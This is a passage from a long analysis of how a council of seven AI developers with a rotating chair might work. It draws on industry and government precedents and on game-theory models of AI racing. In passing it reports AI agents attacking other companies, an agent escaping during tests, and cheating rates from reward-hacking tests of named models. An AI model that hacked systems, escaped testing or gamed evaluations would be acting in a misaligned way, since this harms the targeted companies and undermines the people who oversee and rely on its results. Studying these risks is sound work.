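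The council has since given outsiders more of a say. Its board of advisors grew to 64 member organisations in 2025, and Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Checkout.com Director of IS Jo Vane joins PCI Security Standards Council* reported that the advisors vote on new standards and major revisions before release. But the founders still own the council. Retailers' dispute is with the card companies as a group, so it makes no difference to them which company holds the chair. Rotation solved a problem among the five brands but did nothing for anyone else, and Aidan Gomez fears roughly the same of an AI standards body.

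The council has also had to admit a newcomer. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Leadership Team*, from about 2021 or 2022, lists a sixth company on the policy committee, China's UnionPay, which joined as a "strategic member" rather than a founder. An AI council could create a similar membership category when an eighth developer catches up, although that developer might object to having a lower status than the founders.

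The same list shows that some people stay for many years. De Veyra, who chaired in 2009, was still JCB's representative more than ten years later. The executive director at the time, Lance Johnson, had spent over twenty years at Visa and had represented it on the committee for the first five years. Such people know each other well and have time to return favours, much as Swiss ministers do. But a permanent office led by a former employee of the largest member is less neutral than it looks on paper.

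It is hard to tell whether the chair still rotates, and if it has stopped, few people outside the council seem to have noticed. Sophie Rainford, an American Express executive, chaired the council when it published that list. Her term fits a five-year cycle among the five founders, which would have put American Express in the chair in 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The recent annual report opens with a message from the executive director, Gina Gobeyn, and mostly describes the staff's work.

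### The platforms that fight terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a more direct precedent, because three leading AI companies, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have already taken turns chairing this safety body, which they share with competitors. Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube founded it in June 2017 to stop terrorists from using their platforms. Google, Meta and Microsoft also sit on the board of the Frontier Model Forum.

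GIFCT's main tool is a database of digital fingerprints, called hashes. When one platform finds a video of an attack, it can add the video's hash so that other members can look for copies without sharing the video itself. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, bringing the total to around 2.4 million, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. GIFCT also activated its plan for responding to attacks 14 times that year.

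A match does not oblige a company to delete anything. GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, told CTC, a counter-terrorism centre at the US military academy at West Point, that each company acts on matches under its own policies. The members can therefore share the database even if they disagree about what counts as terrorism. They have agreed on labels for the most serious material, and Fink considers that agreement an underrated success.

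The chair of GIFCT's operating board changes every year, according to the group's *Who We Are*. *Letter from 2021 Operating Board Chair, Monique Meche (Twitter)* describes the handover to YouTube for 2022. Meta chaired in 2023, Microsoft in 2024, YouTube again in 2025 and Meta in 2026. The chair's job appears to be modest. In 2025, for example, YouTube helped to host the yearly members' meeting, while Fink and her staff ran the programmes.

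### Who gets in, and who leaves

The founders' control over membership caused more trouble than the chair did. Paresh Dave reported in WIRED in September 2024 that the founders had refused to admit TikTok. A less reliable source, The Final Boss' *inside the decline of gifct*, adds that TikTok had completed the required training and answered concerns about its ties to China. Meta and YouTube compete with TikTok for viewers and advertisers. Their worries about China may have been sincere, but an outsider could not tell whether they were protecting users or their own short-video businesses.

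Dave also reported that X, as Elon Musk had renamed Twitter, was leaving the board. That August, Reuters' *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* (2024) had relayed a newspaper's report that members were uneasy about Hamas content on X. They thought X's membership and board seat undermined GIFCT's credibility.

If the four founders had repeated the order of 2021 to 2024, X would have taken the chair in 2025, even though the members considered its platform a problem. A fixed rotation gives members no easy way to skip a company. Because X left the board, they didn't have to decide whether to accept it as chair. X ended its membership altogether in 2025, and GIFCT says X left to focus on its own safety work.

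A safety council could lose a member just as easily. If X.ai held a seat on the seven-developer council, Musk would have a voice there too, and he could leave after losing a few votes. GIFCT carried on without X because its database still helps the remaining members. A departure would do much more damage to an agreement to delay dangerous models, since the company that left could release its model while the others waited.

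TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025, one of a record seven new members that also included Anthropic. Fink told CTC that TikTok had worked closely with her staff to meet all the membership criteria, which are now public. Among other things, an applicant must ban terrorist activity in its rules, publish regular transparency reports and commit to human rights. Clear criteria make it harder to reject a rival for commercial reasons, although the board still has to confirm each new member.

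The wider membership now elects up to two board members for one-year terms, in addition to the three remaining founders, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. A human rights assessment recommended a broader board in 2021. The board did not change its rules until 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). Discord, a chat platform, and Twitch, a streaming service, took the two elected seats in 2026. Every chair since 2021 has come from a founding company.

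The founders paid for GIFCT, which gave them a fairly good reason to keep control. GIFCT did not introduce compulsory dues for all members until 2025, when it received about $3.8 million in contributions. An AI council that wanted its smaller members to have an equal voice would be wise to charge every member something from the start.

### Taking turns at developing products

Some research on cooperation between companies seems to favour rotation strongly. Davis and Eisenhardt (2011), in *Rotating Leadership and Collaborative Innovation*, followed eight alliances between large computing and communications companies from 2001 to 2006. Each alliance paired two companies to develop something together, such as a secure network or an internet phone. They conducted 72 interviews at several levels of the companies and split each project into phases to see who made the main decisions in each. They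 judged success by new technology, patent applications, effects on the companies' products, the market's response and the participants' own ratings.

| How the two companies decided | Alliances | Patent applications | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They took turns | 4 | 13, 18, 18 and 19 | 7, 7, 9 and 9 |
| One company mostly led, with some turns | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| They decided by consensus | 2 | 4 and 9 | 2 and 5 |
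| One company led throughout | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The most persuasive comparison is between three alliances of the same two companies, which the researchers call Macbeth and Falstaff. When the companies took turns leading, they filed 19 patent applications and rated the project 9. They used consensus for the other two projects and rated those 5 and 2. Since the companies were the same each time, their general skills and relationship probably don't explain the difference. But the projects also differed, and an internet phone may have been a worse idea than a security chip.

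In one consensus project, Falstaff believed that Macbeth had fully accepted its technical certification process, but Macbeth thought it had only agreed to follow the spirit of the process. The misunderstanding lasted for some time. Developers that reach a vague consensus on "rigorous testing" could easily make the same mistake. A formal vote on a written text would at least reveal the disagreement sooner.

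However, the study is weaker evidence about the seven-developer council than its title suggests, because Davis and Eisenhardt use "rotating leadership" to mean that one company makes most of the decisions alone for a phase and then the other does. In one alliance, a company took charge of the joint engineering team while its partner was distracted by a failed acquisition, and this improved the product. The Swiss president has no such power, and giving it to one AI developer would frighten the other six.

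A safety council would also have a different purpose from a product partnership. When two companies build a product together, both gain if each contributes its best work. A software company lets a hardware company lead for five months because it wants what the hardware company can make. Members of a safety council would mainly promise not to do things, such as releasing a model before anyone has tested it, and a company that quietly broke the promise could gain while its competitors kept it. Taking turns as leader can bring out skills that the other side lacks, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep such a promise.

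The researchers expect rotation to matter less in industries where many firms compete without needing one another's technology. They think consensus or a single leader may suit the work better there. They also studied only experienced partners with good prospects. A pair is also much simpler than a seven-member council, which contains 21 pairs. *The Group Dynamics of Interorganizational Relationships*, a related study of six groups of three companies, warns that a third company can interfere with the work of the other two.

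### Orbán in Moscow

Governments have rotated chairs for longer than companies have, and with more at stake. In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member countries vote on laws. The country that chairs most of its meetings changes every six months. Hungary's turn began on 1 July 2024. Four days later its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, flew to Moscow to see Vladimir Putin about the war in Ukraine.

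Orbán had no authority to speak for the EU in Moscow. Since 2009 a permanent president has chaired the EU's leaders' summits, and a foreign policy chief has chaired its foreign ministers' meetings. Before the trip, the summit president, Charles Michel, said publicly that the rotating presidency had no mandate to deal with Russia on the EU's behalf. Putin nevertheless greeted Orbán as the representative of the country holding the presidency. Orbán went on to Beijing and then to Florida to see Donald Trump, and called the tour a peace mission.

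The other Europeans made the chair less useful to Hungary, though they could not undo the effect of the photographs. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, sent officials instead of commissioners to informal meetings in Hungary. Several governments kept their ministers away. The EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, moved a meeting of foreign ministers from Budapest to Brussels.

Orbán's trip did much less damage than Merz's trip to Libya, because Orbán had no agreement to sign. The EU had already given the dangerous part of the job, talks with foreign governments, to somebody else, and it could say so publicly before he landed. An AI council could do the same by having its permanent office or a named delegation conduct talks with governments, while the chair only ran the meetings.

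Ordinary business also continued under Hungarian chairmanship, and in December ministers agreed to lift the remaining land border checks with Bulgaria and Romania. Hungary's real power over Ukraine policy came from the unanimity rule in foreign affairs. Hungary had been blocking EU money for weapons since 2023, before it took the chair, and it still had its veto after Poland succeeded it in January 2025. This supports the decision to give no member of the seven-developer council a veto, because a difficult member could use one at every meeting, while its time in the chair would be limited.

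The other governments had expected the trouble. In June 2023 the European Parliament questioned whether Hungary could credibly hold the presidency of the EU Council. The governments probably could have changed the order by a qualified majority, and they had changed it in 2016, after Britain voted to leave the EU and gave up its turn. They let Hungary go ahead, perhaps because each of them could imagine being unpopular one day.

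### When half of Yugoslavia's presidency blocked the next chair

Yugoslavia had a collective head of state with eight members, one for each of its six republics and two provinces. After its long-time leader, Josip Broz Tito, died in May 1980, the members took one-year turns as president in a fixed order. For a decade the chair changed hands every May without much trouble.

The next president still needed the votes of five of the eight members, which was a formality as long as everyone respected the rotation. But around 1989 the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, ended the autonomy of the two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, and his allies took over in Montenegro. Serbia could now count on four of the eight votes.

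On 15 May 1991, Stjepan Mesić, the Croatian member of Yugoslavia's presidency, was due to take the chair. He openly wanted more independence for Croatia, and Serbia and its three allies withheld their votes. Mesić got four votes, one too few, and Yugoslavia had no president. The presidency was also the army's commander-in-chief, so for about six weeks nobody clearly commanded the army. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June, and fighting broke out in Slovenia two days later. European mediators persuaded the Serbian side to accept Mesić around the end of June, but by then he had little control over the army. In October the four members on the Serbian side took over the presidency's powers without the others.

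The rules gave one side an easy way to disable the presidency when Yugoslavia was already falling apart. The blocked vote did not cause the war, and an automatic handover to Mesić would hardly have saved the country.

Under the Yugoslav rule, four of the eight members could keep Mesić from taking office by doing nothing. If the rule had required five votes to skip him, he would have taken office on time. The seven-developer council's fixed order prevents members from blocking a chair through inaction. If they wanted a way to pass over a company after a serious accident, they could require five of the seven to vote against the next chair. The EU's arrangement is similar, since the next country takes over unless the others act to change the order.

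Something like Serbia's takeover of other members' seats could also happen among companies. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is one in OpenAI. If one developer bought another, or gained enough influence to direct its vote, it would be partway to a bloc of four. The council would need a rule that companies under common control share a single vote, and it would have to decide how large an investment counts as control.

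### Why OPEC's president cannot make anyone pump less oil

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the body most like a safety council in what it asks of its members, because they promise to limit their own production. If they all pump less oil, the price rises and they all earn more. But each member can earn even more by exceeding its quota while the others keep to theirs.

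OPEC's presidency rotates among the members' oil ministers, usually every year. The president chairs the ministers' conference and can urge members to keep their promises, but can't force them to. The conference's main decisions must be unanimous, so every member has a veto and has agreed to its own quota.

The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC's members together produced more than their quotas allowed 96 per cent of the time from 1982 to 2009, by about 10 per cent on average. They might have pumped even more without quotas, so Colgan also looked at whether countries produced less after joining, and compared members with other oil producers. He found little evidence that OPEC restrained its members, with the possible exception of Saudi Arabia.

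Saudi Arabia cut its oil production from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985, while other OPEC members exceeded their limits. It then gave up and raised its output, and in 1986 the oil price fell by more than half. This was the nearest thing OPEC had to a punishment. It came from the largest producer, regardless of who was president, and it hurt members that had kept to their limits as well as those that had not.

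Compliance with OPEC's production cuts was better for a while after 2017, when Russia and other producers had joined the agreements. But the group looked more disciplined than it was, because Saudi Arabia was cutting more than it had promised and Venezuela's production was falling as its oil industry collapsed.

Members can also leave, as Qatar did in 2019 and Ecuador in 2020. Angola left in January 2024 after rejecting the quota the other members wanted to give it. Colgan thinks countries value OPEC mainly as a political club that brings them diplomatic standing. An AI safety council could likewise survive for decades, with a new chair each year and well-attended meetings, without delaying any models.

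### Why some rotating chairs worked better than others

These cases are few and aren't a random sample. Yugoslavia and Orbán's trip are well known because they went wrong, and a council that changes its chair without incident attracts little attention. Some bodies must also have failed too early to leave many records. Because the cases differ in many ways, comparing them can suggest explanations but can't prove them.

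| Body | Who has to change their behaviour | What happens to those who refuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI council | Mostly shops and processors | Card brands can impose fines or refuse their business | The standard is still in use after twenty years |
| GIFCT | Members, as far as their own policies require | Nothing, if they meet the membership criteria | The database has grown, but one founder left |
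| Council of the EU | Member countries | A court can fine them | Law-making continued under an unpopular chair |
| Yugoslav presidency | Republics and provinces | The presidency needed five votes to act | The country broke up |
| OPEC | Members | Very little, unless Saudi Arabia raises its output | Members usually exceeded their quotas |

All five bodies had a rotating chair, so rotation alone doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed. It seems to have mattered more whether someone other than the chair could enforce the rules, and whether members gained by breaking them. The card companies could enforce their rules through contracts that covered every shop, and none of them gained much when a shop was careless.

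The EU's members often gain from breaking its rules, but a court can fine them for it. In June 2024, less than three weeks before Hungary took the chair, the EU's Court of Justice fined it €200 million, plus €1 million for every day that it continued to break asylum law. The other governments did not have to vote for the fine, and becoming chair did not protect Hungary from it. OPEC has no court to enforce its members' promises to pump less oil, so those promises were unreliable.

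GIFCT shows that rivals can cooperate without enforcement when they lose little by taking part. Sharing a hash takes almost no effort, and a platform does not win customers from its competitors by ignoring one. AI developers may be able to share warnings about model flaws in a similar way, although a warning reveals more to competitors than a hash does. They could probably share a list of emergency contacts under almost any chair.

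An order to delay a profitable model is much more like an oil quota. A company that obeys loses money and its competitors may gain customers, while a company that disobeys may do well. A developer may also be able to hide what a model can do more easily than an oil exporter can hide a tanker.

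## Would competition between developers break the arrangement?

Developers could be as tempted to ignore an order to delay an AI model as OPEC members are to exceed their quotas. An example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation might be.

Suppose a developer loses 10 units of value, in sales and market position, when it delays a release for extra testing. The testing also makes a serious accident less likely. An accident would bring lawsuits and stricter laws for the whole industry, so each delay is worth 4 units to every one of the seven developers, including the one that delays. A developer that delays alone loses 10 and gains 4, a net loss of 6. If all seven delay, each loses 10 and gains 28, a net gain of 18.

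| Other developers that delay | Payoff to a developer that delays | Payoff to a developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 |
| Three | 6 | 12 |
| All six | 18 | 24 |

A developer earns 6 more by releasing on time, whatever the others do. If all seven therefore release on time, each gets 0 instead of the 18 they would get if all delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

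A chair who cannot impose sanctions changes none of these payoffs. Google's representative could propose a delay, win the vote and announce the result to the press, but each developer would still earn 6 more by ignoring the delay, and the same would be true after Meta took over the chair the following January.

A fine could deter violations. If the council detects a violation with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*, a developer expects to pay *pF*, which has to be at least 6. The fine must therefore be at least 12 if the council catches half of all violations, and at least 60 if it catches a tenth. A company might leave the council rather than pay a fine of 60, which is more than three times what a member gains when everyone delays.

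### How much are future delays worth?

The developers would face this choice many times, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose they all delay in every round until somebody cheats, and then nobody ever delays again. Let *d* be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one, which reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. A developer that always delays earns 18 + 18*d* + 18*d*² and so on, or 18/(1 − *d*) in total. A developer that cheats earns 24 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore only requires *d* to be at least 0.25.

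This calculation leaves out the possibility that a company that gets ahead in AI might stay ahead. If *W* is the value of a decisive lead, cooperation requires:

18/(1 − *d*) ≥ 24 + *W*

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Expected number of rounds, if *d* is only the chance of another | Largest *W* at which cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 156 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 336 |

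At a *d* of 0.9, cooperation fails once *W* exceeds 156, almost nine times the gain from a single round in which everyone delays. Few ordinary products are worth that much. But a company that expects the first lab with fully automated AI research to dominate the industry might put *W* far higher. It would probably also have a low *d*, because it expects the race to end soon. So cooperation becomes harder as the decisive period approaches, because *W* rises and *d* falls.

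The punishment is also doubtful. If one developer cheats and the other six keep delaying, those six still gain 14 each. They might well forgive the cheat rather than abandon a safety rule that was working, and a company that foresees this has less reason to fear punishment.

### Can developers know too much about each other?

A safety council would give its members more information about one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that such information can make a race more dangerous.

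In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by taking risks when μ is small.

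A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of information. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for seven teams.

| Conditions | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all seven |
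|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 7, *e* = 1) | 0% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Skill matters a lot, moderate enmity (μ = 7, *e* = 0.5) | 0% | 0.2% | 22% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 1, *e* = 0.5) | 71% | 78% | 75% |

When every team knows how its capability compares with the others', the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that it causes a disaster. If it took more precautions, the runner-up could gain by taking fewer and overtaking it. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

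Full information is safer than private information in the last row of the table, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate. Ignorance is safest in every row, but companies that publish benchmark scores can hardly stay ignorant. With three teams instead of seven, the 38 per cent in the first row would fall to 19 per cent.

This suggests that the council should circulate reports of accidents and flaws but not disclose how capable each unreleased AI system is. A developer that learns it is a few weeks behind may skip a few weeks of testing. The model is very simple, though. Each team chooses its safety level once, no team can respond to what the others do, and only one team can win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than the model predicts, and warn that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

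### When rivals would rather stop

The worked example assumes that every delay reduces the danger a little. But if the danger comes from the most advanced model in existence, six delays achieve nothing when the seventh company carries on. Suppose the benefit of 28 arrives only if all seven delay. A developer that carries on while the others delay then gets *W* instead of 24 + *W*, so it does better to delay with them as long as *W* is below 18.

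The difficulty is now trust between developers. Ignoring *W*, a developer might think that each of the other six will delay with probability *q*, independently of the rest. Delaying is then worthwhile if 28*q*⁶ is at least 10, so *q* must be at least about 0.84. A chair who cannot impose sanctions could still help by giving each company good reason to believe that the other six are really delaying.

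At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends only on the firm that is ahead.

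If another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2 per cent but carries a 3 per cent risk of disaster, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops as well. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by the time the risk overtakes the gain, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to more than two firms.

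The result depends on quick detection and on trust. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race. Faster detection can do harm at that level of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

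In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also slow down and speed up again while safety research catches up. The result depends on four quantities:

- α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit
- β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers its profit
- *g*, the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed
- the effective hazard, which is roughly the risk of disaster per unit of time if both firms race

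If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace indefinitely. Above that level they can, but they may still race if each expects the other to. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α and both firms can see each other's progress, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint then becomes possible at a fifth of the previous level of risk, so a council that funded shared safety research might achieve more than one that debated who should chair it.

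Between the two limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leading firm faces a rival that never slows down. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of current profit from racing and 0.3396 from a temporary slowdown. If two equal firms both keep to the safe pace, each gets 0.4. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to keep it racing, and both firms miss the better outcome.

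Hidden models make a safe pace harder to sustain. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a firm can get well ahead before its rival notices. In an intermediate range of risk, cooperation survives only if the gap between building and releasing a model is short enough. Cooperation can survive more secrecy when developers see more danger. With the figures above, *g* = 0.5 and a constant risk beyond the safe level, raising the effective hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets it survive a gap about seven times as long.

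*Racing to the Precipice* warns that it can do harm for developers to know that a rival is almost level. The two newer models mostly support giving developers information, but about whether a rival has slowed down. In practice it is hard to learn one without the other. An auditor could tell the members only whether each company had kept to its limit, not how far it had got.

Shared disasters do not restrain a race in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner gains such an advantage that the players race however large the catastrophe. This can happen when a company believes its rivals will go ahead anyway. It then faces the disaster whether or not it joins the race, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice.

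*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that belief. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the full range of human abilities. The paper argues that racers overestimate what they would gain by winning, increase the risks and make their opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

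The disagreement is mostly about what companies believe. They can cooperate without much enforcement if they think the danger is real, the lead is temporary and their rivals are willing to stop. If they doubt any of these, the original example, with its temptation payoff of 6, is probably more accurate. Most of the models also have only two firms, and watching one rival is easier than watching six.

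### What could a company gain from its year in the chair?

The chair would have several commercial advantages, including early knowledge of rivals' problems. Suppose X.ai reports that an agent has escaped during tests of a model due in three weeks. If Google is chairing, it learns that the launch may slip. It could bring its own launch forward, or advise an undecided customer not to wait for X.ai.

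This knowledge makes cheating more profitable. If it added 5 to what the chair could earn by breaking an agreed delay, the expected fine would have to be 11 that year instead of 6 to deter cheating. The council could forbid its chair to pass reports to sales staff, but nobody could prove why a company had changed a launch date. It would be safer to send the details to the permanent office and tell the chair only what a decision requires. Competition law is another reason for caution.

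The chair could also gain by choosing when the council votes. Suppose Google holds the chair and plans a release in March, Anthropic plans one in May, and most members want a new test for biological risks. If Google schedules the vote for April and the rule takes effect at once, only Anthropic has to pass the test before its launch, even though Google has not changed anyone's vote. The council could prevent this by also applying every new rule to models already on sale, with the same deadline for everyone.

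Speaking to governments may be the most valuable advantage, but developers disagree about issues such as open models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign a letter defending them. According to Willison (2026), it published its own position three days later. In it, Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but he warned that criminals could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also demanded a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs.

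If Anthropic and Meta chaired the council in successive years, a minister might hear first that copied models were an urgent danger and then that open models drove innovation. This could happen even if both chairs were sincere and gave only speeches the council had approved, because each would still choose which risk to raise in informal conversations.

None of these advantages seems large enough to decide the race. They are too small to keep a company in the council if it thinks it can gain a decisive lead by leaving.

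### What if one developer is well ahead?

The worked example gives all seven developers the same costs, but a company with more customers loses more sales when it delays. Suppose a delay costs the largest developer 30 instead of 10. Even if all seven delay, it gains 28 and loses 30, so it would be better off if nobody delayed, and repeating the arrangement over more rounds would not change that. A small developer that loses only 5 would come out 23 ahead. With one vote each, the small developers could easily order a delay that suited everyone except the largest developer.

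The other six could compensate the largest developer. If each paid it 1, it would gain 4 from a general delay and the others would still gain 17 each. But rivals that pay a market leader to hold back a product would face serious questions from a competition authority.

In the September model by Fudenberg and Koh, the safe outcome requires the leading firm to wait while the one behind develops at full speed until it has caught up. The leader will give up its lead in this way unless safety research is a long way behind, in which case it never stops racing. The council would therefore be least able to restrain its strongest member when safety research was far behind and the danger was greatest.

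### Leaving the council

Any member could leave after losing a vote. In the example with equal costs, a developer that leaves while the other six keep delaying gets 24 instead of 18, and the six get 14 each. The next developer then has the same reason to leave. Leaving stops benefiting the developer that leaves only when three members remain. Those three gain 2 each, and if one of them left, the last two would lose by delaying and would stop too. SAFA happens to have three founders, but different numbers in the example would make the surviving group larger or smaller.

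The members could agree that the arrangement ends as soon as anyone leaves. A company that walked out would then get 0 instead of 18, plus whatever its lead was worth. But any member that disliked a decision could threaten to end the agreement for everyone, which would in effect give each member a veto.

The departure of a company with a weak model may make little difference to the others. But if the danger comes from the strongest model and the company that has it leaves, delays by the remaining companies may achieve nothing.

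### What is the promise of a turn worth?

The prospect of chairing the council could encourage members to stay, because a company that leaves loses its turn, but this incentive is weaker if the turn may come too late to matter. Suppose the seven members draw lots for the order of their one-year terms, and a developer expects the decisive period in AI to fall within the next three years. Before the draw, it has a 3/7 chance, about 43 per cent, of chairing during that time.

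After the draw, four of the seven companies know that they will not chair in the decisive period. If a simple majority could change the order, those four could vote to move themselves to the front. The council would need a higher threshold for changing the order, but the four might refuse to accept one once they knew their places.

Shorter terms would help, but chairs would be less experienced. Six-month terms would raise each member's chance of chairing within three years to 6/7, and five-month terms would give all seven a turn in just under three years.

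The incentive also varies over the cycle. Suppose a company gives each year 0.7 times the weight of the year before. A turn next year is worth 70 per cent of a turn today, and a turn in seven years is worth 8 per cent. A company that has just stepped down has the longest wait for its next turn, so it has the least to lose by leaving, and it would also have spent the past year reading its rivals' incident reports.

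### Do the developers already cooperate?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

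OpenAI supported the work as a company. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to slow it down. OpenAI hoped to help develop the tools for this with other labs, in work led by the US government.

Amodei's September call for slower development, which three rival lab leaders supported, went further than the letter. The Information reported that he also wanted companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

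These appeals show that many people in the industry are worried, but they show less about whether a company would delay. The letter asked for tools that could slow AI down if necessary, and left open when to use them. A lab leader in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for a general slowdown, since each company gains when the others hold back.

The companies' later actions are more informative. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, dates five new models from Google and OpenAI to between 10 and 18 November. The September appeals had evidently not stopped the two companies from releasing models within days of each other. But nobody had agreed on terms for a slowdown, and a company that held back alone would have faced the outcome in the first row of the payoff table.

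Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios, which also reported that the agents had hacked a second company, Modal Labs. So a developer will accept a costly delay after a serious accident of its own. The council would benefit more if developers also paused after a rival's accident.

Joint testing is the best evidence that rival developers can cooperate in practice. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. Each company accepted the risk that a competitor would find and publicize embarrassing faults. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to delay anything or reveal what it was building next. The exercise therefore suggests that developers could share tests and findings through a council, but it is little evidence of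 whether they would let one delay a launch.

### Who would vote to publish the results?

Even sharing test results could divide the members, because some of their models do much better than others. One of Gray Swan's tests measures reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. The figures below give the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some come from Gray Swan's page and the others from a report on the test by the news site InternetUA (2026).

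| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | X.ai | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places among 20 tested for cheating. Grok 4.7 cheated more than sixty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference could also matter outside tests. InternetUA mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

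If the council voted on whether every member must publish such results before each launch, the rule would help OpenAI attract customers and could cost X.ai some of its own. Both could say they were voting on principle, even if their reasons were commercial. Google's interest would depend on the model, since its results range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

A developer could use its turn as chair to exploit differences in test results. OpenAI could propose compulsory publication in the month of its best results, or X.ai could commission a long study of whether the test was fair. Such a study might be justified, because one test of 25 scenarios does not measure everything that makes a model safe, and a developer with poor results may be the first to notice a real flaw in the method.

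Members would find it easier to agree on a disclosure rule that started with models a year or more away. None could be sure how its future models would score, so each would have some reason to want a fair test. But the companies now at the top might still expect to stay there, and today's results would give the others reason to doubt that they could catch up.

Gray Swan publishes its results whatever the council decides, so the chair could not keep a released model's faults secret for long. A council rule would matter more for unreleased models that companies use internally. Outsiders normally cannot test those models without the developer's permission, and rivals need to know about them to trust an agreement to slow down.

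## What could make the council's decisions binding?

When four Swiss ministers outvote three, officials carry out the decision and courts can enforce it. AI developers who lose a council vote have to obey only if they have signed a contract or if a law requires it. Even a contract may not be enough, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can be illegal, and courts don't enforce illegal agreements.

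### Why a vote to delay a model could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever reasons the companies give.

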